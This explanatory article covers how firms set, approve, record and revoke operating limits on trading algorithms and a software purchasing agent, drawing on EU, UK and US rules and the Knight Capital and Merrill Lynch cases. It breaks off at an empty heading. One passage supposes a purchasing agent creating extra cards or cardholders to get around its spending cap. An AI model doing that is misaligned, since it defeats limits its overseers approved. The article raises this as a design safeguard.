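# Human authorisation and revocation of operating limits on automated decision systems

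## What an operating limit is and who is responsible for it

Automated decision systems buy and sell shares, pay suppliers and change records without a person reviewing every step. The firms that run them therefore set bounds in advance, such as the largest order a program may send, the most it may spend in a month, or the actions it may take. Such a bound is an operating limit if something outside the system's decision logic enforces it. For example, a trading program has an operating limit if a separate check would refuse a large order; sending only small orders is not enough.

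An authorised person approves each operating limit, or should, and someone can withdraw that approval. Algorithmic trading has the most detailed rules on how this should work, largely because a faulty trading program can lose a great deal of money within minutes. The main European text is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), which applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm. Its nearest American counterpart is the market access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), which applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give others the means to do so.

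### A trading program and its limits

An invented example makes the parts easier to see. A program sells one company's stock on behalf of an investment firm. The stock trades 400,000 shares a day at $50. The program runs inside these limits:

- 8,000 shares an order, which is 2% of daily volume and worth $400,000;
- two orders a second;
- $5 million of orders a day.

The enforcement point is the component that checks each order against the limits and accepts or refuses it. There may be several. FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), guidance from a futures industry association, describes a maximum order size at the trader, at the broker and at the exchange. The trader uses it to block orders beyond its own risk tolerance, the broker to keep the customer within a limit set in an earlier risk review, and the exchange to block orders big enough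 to distort prices. An order has to pass every check on its way, so the lowest maximum is the one that applies in practice.

Now suppose that a fault makes the program send full-size orders as fast as it may, one every half second. Each order is for exactly 8,000 shares, so the size check passes it. The rate check passes it too. After five and a half seconds twelve orders have gone out, worth $4.8 million. The thirteenth, six seconds after the first, would take the day's total to $5.2 million, and the enforcement point refuses it. (An order for 4,000 shares would still pass, since $200,000 of the day's allowance remains.)

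Without the daily total, none of the other limits would ever stop the program. It would send out $800,000 of orders a second, matching the stock's normal daily volume within 25 seconds and reaching $48 million in a minute, without any single order exceeding the size limit. A per-order limit caps the size of each mistake but not the number of mistakes, and the rate limit controls only how quickly they add up. Even with the daily total in place, 96,000 shares, nearly a quarter of a day's volume, reached the market in under six seconds. A firm that could not accept that would also need a limit on the total over a shorter period.

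Both the US and EU rules ask for some cumulative check. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a broker must reject orders that would breach a credit or capital threshold in aggregate, as well as individual orders of the wrong price or size. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's securities markets authority, covers the common case where an algorithm splits a large order into small ones. Supervisors expect more than a check on each small order, because an algorithm stuck in a loop could keep sending acceptable ones indefinitely.

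The limit's effect also depends on what counts toward the total. The European Commission requires firms to count every order as soon as they send it to the trading venue. If the invented firm counted only completed sales, twelve orders could sit unfilled in a slow market while the total stayed at zero, and the limit would not block the thirteenth.

The best-known real case is Knight Capital, an American broker, on 1 August 2012. According to the US securities regulator, the SEC, Knight had incorrectly installed new code in its order router, which triggered an old, defective function that could not recognise when orders had been filled. In 45 minutes the router sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and Knight eventually lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* records over 4 million executions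 in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. That is roughly 100 shares per execution, so small that hardly any plausible per-order limit would have caught the fault.

Knight had a capital threshold for the firm as a whole. Quimbee's legal case summary, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, explains that the firm's risk-monitoring tool was not linked to order entry, so orders kept flowing after the total had passed the threshold. Because nothing enforced the threshold, Knight had no operating limit on its total.

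### Authorisation, expiry and the fallback limit

An authorisation is the act by which a person with the right to do so puts a limit or permission into force. It turns a figure in a configuration file from a setting into an approved limit. The person who gives it is the approver, who acts in a stated role. The role matters because the same employee might have the right to approve the 8,000-share limit as a risk manager but not as a trader. To avoid conflicts of interest, FIA recommends that authorised staff independent of trading manage the setting and amending of position limits whenever possible.

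An authorisation can end in two ways. It may reach its expiry, the moment fixed in advance at which it lapses, or somebody may withdraw it earlier, which is revocation. (Revocation is narrower than a kill function, which cancels outstanding actions and stops new ones at once, and unlike a circuit breaker it does not happen automatically when some measured quantity crosses a threshold.)

Revoking a limit can give a program more freedom than it had before. A limit restricts the program, but authorising one also permits the program to act up to that limit. Someone who approves a limit of 8,000 shares an order has approved sales of up to 8,000 shares at a time, and someone who withdraws that approval wants the program to do less. But if the software carries out the withdrawal by deleting the number, the enforcement point has nothing to compare an order with. Depending on how a programmer wrote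 the check, an order for 80,000 shares might then go through.

A limit therefore needs a fallback limit, a stricter one that applies once the authorisation has expired or somebody has revoked it. The fallback limit may be zero, but it has to be stricter than the original, or revocation changes nothing. Somebody also has to approve it beforehand, because a person revoking a limit in a hurry is in a poor position to work out a new one. FIA applies the same logic where nobody has set a limit, and says the system should prevent orders in any instrument that has no order size limit.

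### Approving the system, its limits or one action

When someone at a firm reports that "risk approved it", the sentence can refer to three different acts. European trading rules treat them separately.

Approving the system means allowing it to run. The European Commission requires a person designated by senior management to authorise the deployment or substantial update of a trading algorithm. That person decides whether the firm's tests show that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways, keeps working in stressed markets, and can be switched off where necessary.

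Approving the limits means deciding how much the program may do once it runs. Before deployment, the firm must limit the number of instruments traded, the price, value and number of orders, the positions taken, and the number of trading venues used. For these limits, the regulation places the duty on the firm without naming who must approve them. ESMA partly addresses this by advising that trading, risk management and compliance staff set pre-trade limits together, with support from IT.

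Approving one action means letting through a particular order that a limit has blocked. The regulation allows this for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, after the risk management function has verified the order and a designated individual has authorised it. The person operating the system can confirm an order past a soft block but cannot override a hard block.

Suppose the limit is 8,000 shares per order. If the designated individual lets a single order for 10,000 through, the limit for the next order is still 8,000. If the approver of the limit raises it to 10,000 instead, every later order may be that large. Neither decision is evidence that the program works properly, and approving the program again after a software update does not show that anybody has looked at the limits again. However, a new limit can reopen the approval of the program, because ESMA lists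 changed risk thresholds among the changes after which a firm should consider retesting the algorithm.

The other approvals are still needed when a person approves each action. Some firms have a trader authorise orders before they are sent. ESMA's position is that the rules on algorithmic trading still apply, because a computer has determined the price, timing or size of the order, though these firms may argue otherwise.

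### A purchasing agent

The other invented example is an agent that buys office supplies. An agent is a program built on a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools. This one may spend up to $1,000 a month and up to $100 per purchase, and its list of permitted tools lets it search suppliers' catalogues, fill a basket and pay with one virtual card.

Commercial products already work much like this. Stripe's *Issuing for agents*, documentation from a payments company, describes cards for software agents with monthly and per-purchase caps and restrictions on the type of merchant. It also shows why the spending cap depends on the list of tools. A Stripe customer can give an agent the means to create new cards, which would let the agent get around the cap on any one card. Stripe also offers a cap across all of one cardholder's cards, but an agent with the right permissions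 can get around that by creating another cardholder. The purchasing agent's cap therefore holds only if its permitted tools cannot create cards or cardholders.

Stripe's *Issuing spending controls* describes a default limit of $500 a day, which Stripe applies to a new card if the customer sets no limit. This is much better than no limit, but it would be a poor fallback for the purchasing agent because it allows about $15,000 a month, fifteen times what the approver had allowed. Stripe also warns that its spending totals can lag by up to 30 seconds. A 30-second delay hardly matters for office supplies, but it would let the trading program send about 70 full orders, worth $28 million, before the first refusal, instead of twelve.

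An operating limit is supposed to bound a system's decision logic. An instruction to an agent not to spend more than $1,000 is only an input to that logic, so it is not an operating limit. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification for purchases by software agents, similarly requires the checks on a purchase to run in deterministic code, whether or not a language model handles the rest of the exchange.

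AP2 also illustrates the difference between approving an action and approving limits. When the user is present, they see the finished basket and approve that purchase and its payment. When the user is absent, they have approved only a set of constraints beforehand, in a mandate (a signed, machine-readable authorisation), and the agent signs the particular purchase itself. The merchant and the payment side then check the purchase against the constraints.

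In the card industry, "authorization" means the approval or refusal a card payment receives before it goes through, which can be confused with human authorisation of an operating limit. Stripe lets its customers make this decision themselves, and by default they have two seconds before the card's standard rules take over. Hardly anyone could read and judge a purchase in that time, so a program will usually decide, and its decision is a check at an enforcement point. The human authorisation came earlier, when somebody approved the rules the program applies.

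### Who answers for the limit

The approver is a person, but the legal duty to have working limits generally falls on the firm. The European Commission holds the firm fully responsible even if it buys its trading software or pays another company to run it. ESMA concludes that the firm should take an active part in choosing the limit values instead of accepting the supplier's, and should be able to suspend trading without the supplier's consent.

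When a customer trades through a broker's access to the exchange, the broker must apply its own limits, whatever limits the customer already has. European rules give the broker the sole right to set or change its limits, and the American rule puts them under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". SEC staff apply this even within a corporate group. According to their *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), which does not have the force of a rule, a broker may not let an affiliated broker that trades through it control the limits, and only the broker providing access may adjust them during the day. The reason is presumably that a customer who could change the limits would be deciding how much of the broker's money to put at risk.

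The American rule has one exception. After due diligence, a broker may sign a written contract giving control of specific regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker and is closer to the final client. The exception does not cover the credit, capital and order-size limits, and the broker that provides access always keeps overall responsibility. That broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. The certificate covers the system of controls as a whole, so it cannot replace an approval of the 8,000-share limit.

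Responsibility is much less settled for purchasing agents. AP2 lists the user, the agent's developer, the merchant and the card issuer among the parties who might be accountable when an agent makes a fraudulent or incorrect purchase. Under the specification, the merchant verifies that the agent may buy the particular basket, and the provider of the payment credential verifies that the agent may pay for it. The specification does not cover the details of dispute resolution.

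### What the approval record must answer

When a limit turns out to have been wrong, people who were not in the room have to reconstruct the decision from the approval record. For material changes to trading software, the European Commission requires a record of when the change was made, who made it, who approved it and what it was. A limit needs somewhat more, because its approval goes on permitting things every day until it ends. Whether the firm keeps the record in an ordinary database or in a tamper-evident log, which makes later alterations detectable, the record should answer these questions:

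- Who approved the limit, and in what role? The person who typed in the number may be someone else.
- What value did they approve, and for what? "8,000 shares" is incomplete without the program, the stock, and the words "an order".
- On what authority? The record should point to the rule or delegation that gave this approver the right to approve a limit of this size.
- Why this value? SEC staff expect a broker to be able to show why it selected a particular credit or capital threshold and how that threshold meaningfully limits its exposure. "2% of daily volume" is the beginning of an answer, and somebody still has to explain why 2%.
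- Until when? AP2 recommends that a mandate for an absent user expire as soon as the task allows. A standing trading limit will run longer, but it too needs an end date or a date for review.
- How can it be withdrawn? The record should state who may revoke the authorisation, how they do it, and which fallback limit then applies.

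## Setting a limit and choosing who may approve it

The invented trading program came with a ready-made limit of 8,000 shares an order. At a real firm, somebody has to see that the program needs such a limit, propose a value and get someone else to approve it. The work has five steps:

1. List the limits the system needs.
2. Choose a method for working out each value.
3. Give each limit an owner, a named person who keeps the value suitable and answers for it.
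4. Obtain approval from people who do not profit from a loose limit.
5. Set a date for review.

Whoever sets a limit should choose the method for calculating it before choosing the value, because a trading desk that starts from the number it wants can nearly always find an argument for it afterwards.

### The limits a trading program needs

European law supplies a list for the first step. The European Commission regulation on algorithmic trading, which the industry calls RTS 6, has a chapter on the *Resilience of Trading Systems*. Article 15 in that chapter requires five controls on orders before they reach a trading venue:

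- Price collars block or cancel orders priced outside set bounds.
- A maximum order value blocks orders worth an unusually large amount of money.
- A maximum order volume blocks orders for an unusually large number of shares.
- A message limit caps the number of instructions to submit, change or cancel orders.
- An execution throttle counts how often a strategy has run and disables the trading system after a set number of repeats, until a designated member of staff re-enables it.

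ESMA expects all five for every instrument that a firm trades by algorithm. A firm may leave one out if it does not apply, or if another control already does the same job, but must justify the omission in its annual self-assessment.

Each of the five controls stops some faults that the other four let through, even though two of them can set the same limit. At $50 a share, for example, a maximum of 8,000 shares is also a maximum of $400,000. Suppose the invented program has those two maximums, a price collar of 5% either side of the market price, a cap of 20 messages a second, and a throttle that trips after 50 repeats.

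A misplaced decimal point makes the program offer 8,000 shares at $5 instead of $50. The order is no larger than usual, and its value of $40,000 is only a tenth of the maximum. If it reached the exchange, the shares would sell to the highest bidder first and then to lower bidders, down to $5 if necessary. The price collar blocks the order because $5 is below the minimum allowed price of $47.50.

Collars also have to limit price moves over a period of time. Ten orders, each priced 4% below the last trade, would all pass a 5% check on single orders but could still take the price from $50 to about $33. A second collar that compares each order with the price ten minutes earlier would refuse the second order, at $46.08.

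When the share price changes, an order can exceed one of the value and volume limits without exceeding the other. If the price has fallen to $10 and the program is set to raise $400,000, it will try to sell 40,000 shares, a tenth of a normal day's volume. The order's price is correct and its value is within the limit, so only the volume limit stops it. If instead the company merges every ten shares into one and nobody updates the program, the price jumps to $500. An order for 8,000 shares is then worth $4 million, and only the value limit stops it.

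The message limit deals with a program that changes the price of a single 100-share order a thousand times a second. Limits on order size and price would not stop the program, because every version of the order is small and sensibly priced. A cap of two new orders a second would not help either, because there is only one order.

Finally, a program might get stuck in a slow loop, buying 500 shares at $50.02 and selling them at $49.98 every 30 seconds, losing $20 each round. Its orders are small, it sends few messages, and its position returns to zero after each round. The throttle disables the program after 25 minutes, when it has lost $1,000.

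The program's $5 million daily total is not one of the five. It is closer to the market and credit risk limits that Article 15 requires separately, which must reflect factors including the firm's capital, trading strategy and experience with algorithmic trading. According to SEC staff, the American market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, also calls for controls against duplicate orders. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and large investment firms, includes stale data among the risks that need a control. Stale data can defeat a price collar. If the market price has fallen to $40 but the program's data feed has frozen at $50, the collar will reject correctly priced orders and accept mispriced ones.

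The purchasing agent's caps of $100 a purchase and $1,000 a month leave similar gaps. Neither cap stops the agent from paying $95 for a stapler, buying 400 boxes of paper clips at 20 cents each, or placing the same $90 order ten times. For an office-supplies budget, those mistakes may not justify three more limits, but someone should consider the question before the agent starts.

### Working out the values

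ESMA expects each firm to set its own method for calibrating its limits and to document the rationale, using quantitative data. For the order-size limit, the data could supply a floor and a ceiling. Suppose that in three months of tests, the largest order the program had good reason to send was for 6,200 shares. A limit below that would block normal business. Suppose also that in past trading, orders of up to about 10,000 shares usually filled within half a percent of the quoted price, while larger orders moved the price much further. The limit should then fall between 6,200 and 10,000 shares. Choosing 8,000, or 2% of daily volume, leaves some room on both sides. Another firm might settle on 7,000 or 9,000, but no firm could use these figures to justify a limit of 500,000, which is more than the stock trades in a day.

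ESMA lists the factors that the method should at least take into account: the type of trading activity, the signals the program may act on, the instruments, the venues, the firm's risk tolerance, and prices, liquidity and volatility. Considering the signals corrects a weakness in the invented calculation, because three months of tests show only how the program responded to the signals it happened to receive. ESMA asks firms to consider the full range of signals the program is designed to act on, including those from machine-learning models. Some of these might produce a legitimate order for more than 6,200 shares, or a wrong one that no test revealed.

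According to SEC staff, a broker setting a customer's credit threshold should look into the customer's business, finances and trading patterns, record its decision, and keep checking whether the threshold is still appropriate. The staff accept that the final dollar amount is a matter of reasonable business judgment, but the broker still needs reasons for the amount it chooses.

A limit can also be too tight. FIA warns exchanges against overly restrictive order-size limits, and firms face the same problem on a smaller scale. If the 8,000-share limit blocked good orders every day, traders would routinely ask for exceptions and approvers would start granting them out of habit.

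Fixed limits also go out of date. If trading in the stock falls to 100,000 shares a day, an order for 8,000 is 8% of daily volume instead of 2%. A firm can avoid this by setting the limit as a percentage of daily volume, but then a burst of unusual trading raises the limit just when something may be going wrong. A percentage of average volume with a fixed maximum avoids both problems fairly well.

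### Who may decide

The owner of a limit and its approver should usually be different people. The owner monitors whether the value still fits, and the approver decides whether it takes effect. The PRA's *Algorithm approval process*, part of supervisory statement SS5/18, requires every algorithm to have assigned owners who are accountable for its use and performance before anyone approves it. Limits need owners too, but *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls*, by the law firm Linklaters, reports that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found the ownership of trading controls sometimes poorly defined.

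Approval is harder to arrange, because the people who know most about a limit often gain from loosening it. A trader benefits from a loose limit because it never blocks their orders, and the firm bears much of the loss if an oversized order goes wrong. Yet the trader probably knows the stock better than anyone in the risk department. Separation of duties addresses this by ensuring that no one person can propose a limit, approve it and enter it into the system. The trader can propose a limit of 8,000 shares and supply the evidence, a risk manager can approve or refuse it, and a third person can enter it.

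Rule 15c3-5 gives the broker exclusive control of the limits. The SEC (2010) explained the rule by describing brokers who let customers send orders to an exchange under the broker's identifier without any checks, and others who relied on customers' assurances that they had controls. It calculated that a faulty algorithm placing 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, could send 120,000 orders worth $720 million if the problem went unnoticed for two minutes.

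A broker may still use another company's software for its checks if the developer is independent of the customer. SEC staff judge independence by the substance of the relationship, so business dealings with the customer can disqualify a developer even without ownership ties.

The broker's exclusive control over its limits and the chief executive's annual certificate do not determine who inside the broker decides those limits. If a trading desk sets its own limits, they are still under the broker's control.

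Article 11 of RTS 6, a European Commission regulation, requires someone inside the firm, designated by senior management, to review any proposed material change to the production environment (the systems the firm uses for live trading) before it takes effect. Bigger changes require a deeper review. The regulation counts risk control systems as part of that environment, so on a natural reading a material change to a limit also needs this review.

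The article does not require the reviewer to be independent of trading. Other parts of RTS 6 support such independence by separating the tasks of trading desks from those of risk control and compliance, and by requiring that risk and compliance staff have enough authority to challenge the people responsible for the trading when markets become disorderly or when staff suspect abuse. Slightly oddly, the risk function must verify a single blocked order before it can go out, but RTS 6 does not specify who must approve the limit itself, which may govern thousands of orders.

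SS5/18 is more explicit about independence. Before a firm approves an algorithm, the PRA expects all relevant functions to sign off on the risks that concern them, under both normal and severe but plausible conditions. These functions include the front office (traders and their managers) and risk and control functions independent of it. The necessary risk controls must also be in place, including limits on order size that take account of market liquidity. These expectations apply to firms the PRA supervises, but Grant Thornton's *Firms urged to act as FCA review reveals shortfalls* notes that the Financial Conduct Authority also drew on SS5/18 when it reviewed other trading firms in 2025.

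The PRA would also not expect a firm to break a significant change into smaller ones that each receive less rigorous testing. Splitting an increase to a limit can avoid scrutiny in the same way. If a firm allows increases of up to 20% without a full review, thirteen 20% increases in a row will raise an 8,000-share limit to more than 80,000. The firm should therefore measure each increase from the last value that received a full review.

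An independent approver needs a way to put the decision into effect. The PRA's *Risk Management and Other Systems and Controls functions*, another chapter of SS5/18, requires the risk function to have the authority to restrict algorithmic trading or impose further limits on it. But the controls are often in the trading desk's own systems, which risk managers may be unable to access. In that case, the PRA expects a policy that states how changes are made and who may alter a control when the risk function tells them to. Without such a policy, a risk manager could approve a limit of 8,000 shares and have no way to ensure that nobody enters 80,000 instead.

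ESMA's recommendation of a joint decision comes closest to explaining how to choose the actual number. Risk managers contribute the firm's overall risk limits, compliance staff the legal constraints, and traders their knowledge of the market and the needs of the business. Any later change should also involve risk management and compliance. A firm that outsources its risk management still needs someone in-house to take the risk manager's role in setting the limits.

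The same guidance includes a test of independence that ESMA wrote for the people who monitor trading, but it suits approvers equally well. They should not report to the trader or take part in the trader's work, and they need the powers, tools and procedures to challenge the trader. The head of a trading desk fails this test for the desk's own traders. An IT department also fails because it lacks the means to challenge them, even though it may be the only department able to change the limit.

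The clearest demands for an independent approver thus come from guidance. A firm can follow the binding rules, Rule 15c3-5 and RTS 6, fairly closely and still leave the choice of limits to people who would prefer not to be restricted by them.

### Merrill Lynch's limits

Merrill Lynch, the brokerage arm of Bank of America, set its order limits so high that they stopped almost nothing. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) reports a limit of 5 million shares an order for one stock that traded around 79,000 shares a day, so a single order for about 63 days' volume could have passed. Some other trading strategies had limits as high as 25 million shares, which Merrill cut to 50,000 after the investigation began.

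The SEC found that Merrill had caused market disruptions on at least 15 occasions between late 2012 and mid-2014. The firm agreed to pay a $12.5 million penalty, at the time the largest for breaking the market access rule.

The worst disruption came on 17 May 2013, in the shares of Anadarko Petroleum. *Six Exchanges Collectively Fine Merrill Lynch $3 Million* (Bats, NYSE and Nasdaq, 2016), which announced a further fine, describes it. With less than a minute of trading left, a Merrill trader entered an order to sell 400,000 shares at the market price, about 12% of the stock's average daily volume. Part of the order seemed to be stuck in the firm's system. The trader then entered another order for 150,000 shares and set an algorithm to sell them aggressively. By the time both orders had gone through, the price had dropped from $90.24 to one cent. The exchanges cancelled every trade at or below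 $87.56.

Merrill's limit would have allowed an order for 10 million shares, according to a Reuters report in Fortune's *Bank of America Has to Pay $15.5 Million for Causing ‘Mini-Flash Crashes’* (2016). The larger of the trader's two orders was for 400,000 shares, or 4% of that. If 400,000 shares were 12% of average daily volume, the stock traded about 3.3 million shares a day, and a limit of 2% of daily volume would have been about 67,000 shares, which would have blocked both orders. A check for exact duplicates would probably have missed the second order, because it was for a different number of shares.

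The speed of execution also mattered. SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*, a legal commentary on the case, describes a customer's order for 200,000 shares of Tyco International that Merrill was meant to execute over a day. A trader mistakenly sent it to the market for immediate execution, and the price rose 4% in less than two seconds. The same order might have been harmless if spread over the day, so a single size limit for every kind of trading works badly. The limit has to be high enough for the slowest strategy, which means it does little to restrain the fastest.

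Merrill had taken many of the steps involved in approving limits. According to SEC Actions, senior managers of the business units selected many of the thresholds. As of July 2011, most orders from one unit were subject to hard blocks at $250 million and at between 5 million and 25 million shares. Merrill also reviewed its controls periodically and concluded that they were functioning as expected. The blocks did function in that they would have stopped an order for 30 million shares, but Merrill never considered in its reviews whether blocks set that high were effective, and nobody adjusted them.

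A limit can have a senior approver, a working enforcement point and a clean review, and still be too high to restrain anything. Merrill had warnings of this problem with its own limits. Bats, NYSE and Nasdaq counted more than 200 petitions from Merrill to treat trades as clearly erroneous. Each petition concerned an order that the firm's controls had failed to stop, so together the petitions were a fair record of what the limits let through.

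Merrill settled without admitting or denying the findings. According to Fortune, a Bank of America spokesman said that the erroneous trades had been cancelled in "most instances", that the bank knew of no client who had been harmed, and that Merrill believed its controls complied with current rules and regulators' expectations. The cancellations reduce the harm considerably, but the statement about harm covered only clients, and a sudden price collapse can also hurt other people trading the same stock. In the Anadarko case, trades between $87.56 and $90.24 were not cancelled. The claim of compliance was about Merrill's controls at the time of the settlement, after it had cut its limits, so it is not a defence of the old limits.

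Merrill's business units set their own limits. In its announcement, the SEC objected to the values of those limits but did not criticise the choice of approvers. An independent risk manager who approved a limit of 5 million shares without looking up the stock's daily volume would have left the same gap. Independence removes a motive for accepting a bad limit, but someone still has to compare the limit with the stock's trading volume. The problem would have been hard to miss if Merrill had written down the daily volume next to the limit.

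### One approver or a committee

Once a firm has found independent people, it has to decide how many of them should approve the limit. With one approver, everyone, including the approver, knows who has to explain why the limit is 8,000. One person can also act quickly. In a committee of eight, each member can assume that someone else has checked the arithmetic, and minutes that record only "the committee approved" do not show whether anyone did.

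A single approver, however, may be ill, mistaken, or under pressure from a trader who brings in a lot of money. One person is also unlikely to have all the knowledge that ESMA wants from trading, risk management and compliance. RTS 6 is intended to achieve what the European Commission calls "reduced dependency on a single person or unit".

A majority vote is a poor way to combine the knowledge of trading, compliance and risk management. If two votes out of three are enough, trading and compliance can outvote the risk manager on a question of risk. The PRA's sign-off avoids this because each function answers for the risks relevant to it. Even if the compliance officer is satisfied about the law, the risk manager can still hold up the approval over the size of a possible loss.

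For most limits, it is probably better to collect these separate answers and have one named approver put the limit into force. The approver should be able to refuse a limit that everyone else supports, but not to approve one over the risk function's objection. If the approver is the risk manager, the second condition is met automatically. Two people may be enough for a small change in a well-understood market, but the full group is worth the delay when a limit could threaten the firm's capital.

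Lowering a limit should require a less formal process than raising it. A risk manager who suspects that 8,000 shares is too much should be able to reduce the limit to 4,000 at once and explain afterwards. If the reduction is a mistake, the firm might miss some trades, whereas a mistaken increase could cost it far more before the group next meets. A lower limit can still do damage if the program is in the middle of reducing a dangerous position, so the person lowering it should check what the program is doing.

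A five-person company with an automated purchasing agent has no risk team, but it can still have someone other than the agent's user approve the agent's limit, such as whoever manages the budget. If the company's owner both uses the agent and approves its limit, the roles are no longer separate, but the owner at least bears the loss.

None of these arrangements makes up for failing to check the limit's value. The chief executive's certificate did not make up for it at Merrill, where the SEC found violations of the certification requirement in both 2013 and 2014.

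### Setting the review date

The approver should fix the review date at the moment of approval, while the reasons for the value are fresh. The market access rule requires a review at least once a year, and RTS 6 an annual self-assessment. The European Commission has the risk management function draw up the European report, internal audit check it where the firm has such a function, and senior management approve it. ESMA prescribes no interval for recalibrating a limit, but the likelihood that the underlying figures will change should determine how often a firm does it. (Small recalibrations can also add up to a large change that nobody has tested.)

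A year is a long time to leave a limit tied to trading volume unreviewed. The approver of the 8,000-share limit might set a review in three months, or sooner if average daily volume falls below 200,000 shares, when the limit would equal 4% of that volume. A share split or a new trading strategy should also prompt an earlier review. ESMA expects firms to test their controls before deployment, and again after any event suggesting they are not working as designed or any major change in market conditions that could make them ineffective.

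The reviewer needs evidence that the limit is set at a suitable value, as well as proof that the block works. ESMA expects firms to collect statistics on how often each control has been triggered. A limit that blocks twenty good orders a day is probably too low. If nothing has ever been blocked, the limit is harder to judge, because the program may have behaved well. Comparing the limit with the largest orders that passed helps to show whether it is too high. If the largest order in three months was for 6,200 shares, a limit of 8,000 is close enough to stop a serious mistake. With a limit of 5 million, there would still be no blocked orders or malfunctions on record, but an order 800 times the size of the largest one in those three months would get through.

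## Recording the approval

Once the approver agrees to a limit of 8,000 shares per order, someone has to record the decision in enough detail for others to check, renew or withdraw the limit.

### The fields of the record

The table shows a complete approval record for the invented limit. In this example, the firm began with a pilot, in which the program traded in the live market under a limit of 500 shares per order. *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a study of ten trading firms by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, describes small pilot trades like these as good practice.

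| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Limit identifier and version | ORD-17, version 2 |
| What it covers | Shares per order, selling program, one company's stock, all venues; hard block |
| Old value | 500 shares (version 1, for the pilot) |
| New value | 8,000 shares |
| Proposed by | Tom Reyes, trader |
| Approver and role | Anna Holt, market risk manager; the firm's limits policy lets this role approve orders of up to $500,000 |
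| Evidence seen | Test report of 2 October 2026 (largest justified order: 6,200 shares); average volume of 400,000 shares a day; study of past trades (orders up to about 10,000 shares usually filled within 0.5% of the quoted price) |
| Reason | 2% of daily volume; above the largest justified order and below the size at which orders start to move the price sharply |
| Start | 12 October 2026, 08:00 New York time |
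| Expiry | 12 January 2027, 08:00 New York time |
| Early review | If average volume falls below 200,000 shares a day, or after a share split or a change of strategy |
| Fallback limit | 500 shares |
| Who may revoke | Anna Holt, her deputy or the head of compliance |
| Entered by | Priya Nair, IT operations |

The identifier and version let other records show exactly which limit applied. For example, a log entry can show that the enforcement point accepted an order under version 2 of ORD-17.

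The old value shows the size of the change. An increase from 500 shares to 8,000 is sixteenfold and deserves a thorough review, while an increase from 7,500 to 8,000 is a small adjustment unless it is the latest of many.

The record should have separate entries for the evidence the approver saw and the reason for approving. Suppose the program's orders move the price far more than anyone expected. If Holt saw a daily volume of 400,000 shares when the true figure was 100,000, the firm's data was wrong. If she saw the right figure, the problem lies in her judgment or the firm's method. The evidence entry should also point to a dated file, because the numbers in a live spreadsheet will change.

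By signing this record, Holt also approves the fallback limit of 500 shares. Under that limit, a runaway program sending full-size orders would take about 100 seconds, instead of six, to reach its $5 million daily total. That is still fast, but it gives the staff some chance to react.

The record includes the time as well as the date because the firm may have to establish which version applied to a particular order. ESMA states firms must timestamp every material change, and a sixteenfold increase in order size surely counts as one.

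### What trading firms write down

Many of the ten firms in the British review kept part of this information in an inventory of their algorithms. According to the FCA, the good inventories described what each algorithm was meant to do, who owned it, who was approved to operate it and which markets it traded in. Some also listed each algorithm's risk parameters. Other inventories did not name the approved operators.

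The FCA's description of good inventories mentions approval only for the people who operate the algorithm. A firm's inventory could therefore fit that description and list every operator, owner and parameter, yet the firm could still be unable to tell who approved a limit of 8,000 shares.

The review found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten firms. Firms that had poorly defined who owned those controls had also not documented who owned them. The FCA reminded firms that their policies must clearly define who is responsible for managing the controls.

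The FCA describes its findings with words such as "some" and "many" rather than counts, so readers cannot tell from the review how common each gap is. In *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom-of-information request that September, the FCA disclosed that it had followed up by asking two firms for attestations, which are formal assurances about meeting the requirements, and had made no further data requests since the review.

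### From the record to the running limit

Even a perfect record of an approval is of little use if the live system uses a different limit. If Holt approves a limit of 8,000 shares and Nair types 80,000, the form of the record largely determines whether anybody notices.

Many firms would record the approval in a ticket (an entry in the software that tracks internal requests) or in the minutes of a committee. Either can hold the full evidence and reasoning, and both are cheap. But the only link between the approval and the live system is the person who reads the approved value and types it in. After Nair's mistake, the ticket still shows 8,000 while the enforcement point uses 80,000, and the mismatch remains until someone compares the two. A program that compares them every night would fix much of this weakness, provided the ticket stores the value in a field the program can read.

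A firm can instead keep its limits in a configuration file under version control, where software records every change with its author, date and previous text. A rule blocks any change to the official file until a required reviewer approves it, and deployment software then copies the file to the live system. With this arrangement, Holt would see the actual line that replaces 500 with 80,000 and could reject it.

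Here the deployment software applies the approved limit to the live system, and it can fail. One server may miss the update, or the enforcement point may read the file only when it starts, so the old limit stays in force until the next restart. An engineer with access to the live system may also change the number there directly. The approved version of a file and the version on a live machine can differ, as they did when Knight Capital installed its router code incorrectly.

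The firm also has to configure the review rule so that a change to this line needs approval from market risk. Programmers usually review each other's changes, and a colleague of Nair's could confirm that the file is correctly formatted without knowing whether 8,000 shares is a sensible limit. The firm also has to make the enforcement point read the expiry date, because otherwise the limit applies until somebody replaces it.

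ESMA recommends writing the values of hard blocks into the algorithm's own code where possible. Changing a limit then means changing the program, so the change is recorded and reviewed like any other code change. But a fault in the program could also disable the limit, so a separate check is still worth having. Many of the firms that the FCA reviewed ran their controls on an internal server, and an order that breached a control could not leave the firm.

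With a signed mandate, the approver digitally signs a file that contains the limit. The enforcement point reads the limit from that file, so the approved value and the running value cannot differ. The approver computes the signature with a private key that nobody else should hold, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If Nair changes 8,000 to 80,000, the signature no longer matches and the enforcement point rejects the file.

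Signing does not help if orders can reach the market without passing through the enforcement point, or if Holt signs without checking what she is approving. Signing also makes mistakes more disruptive. A damaged file or an expired key could stop the program halfway through reducing a dangerous position, unless the firm has arranged for the fallback limit to apply.

### How Mandato works

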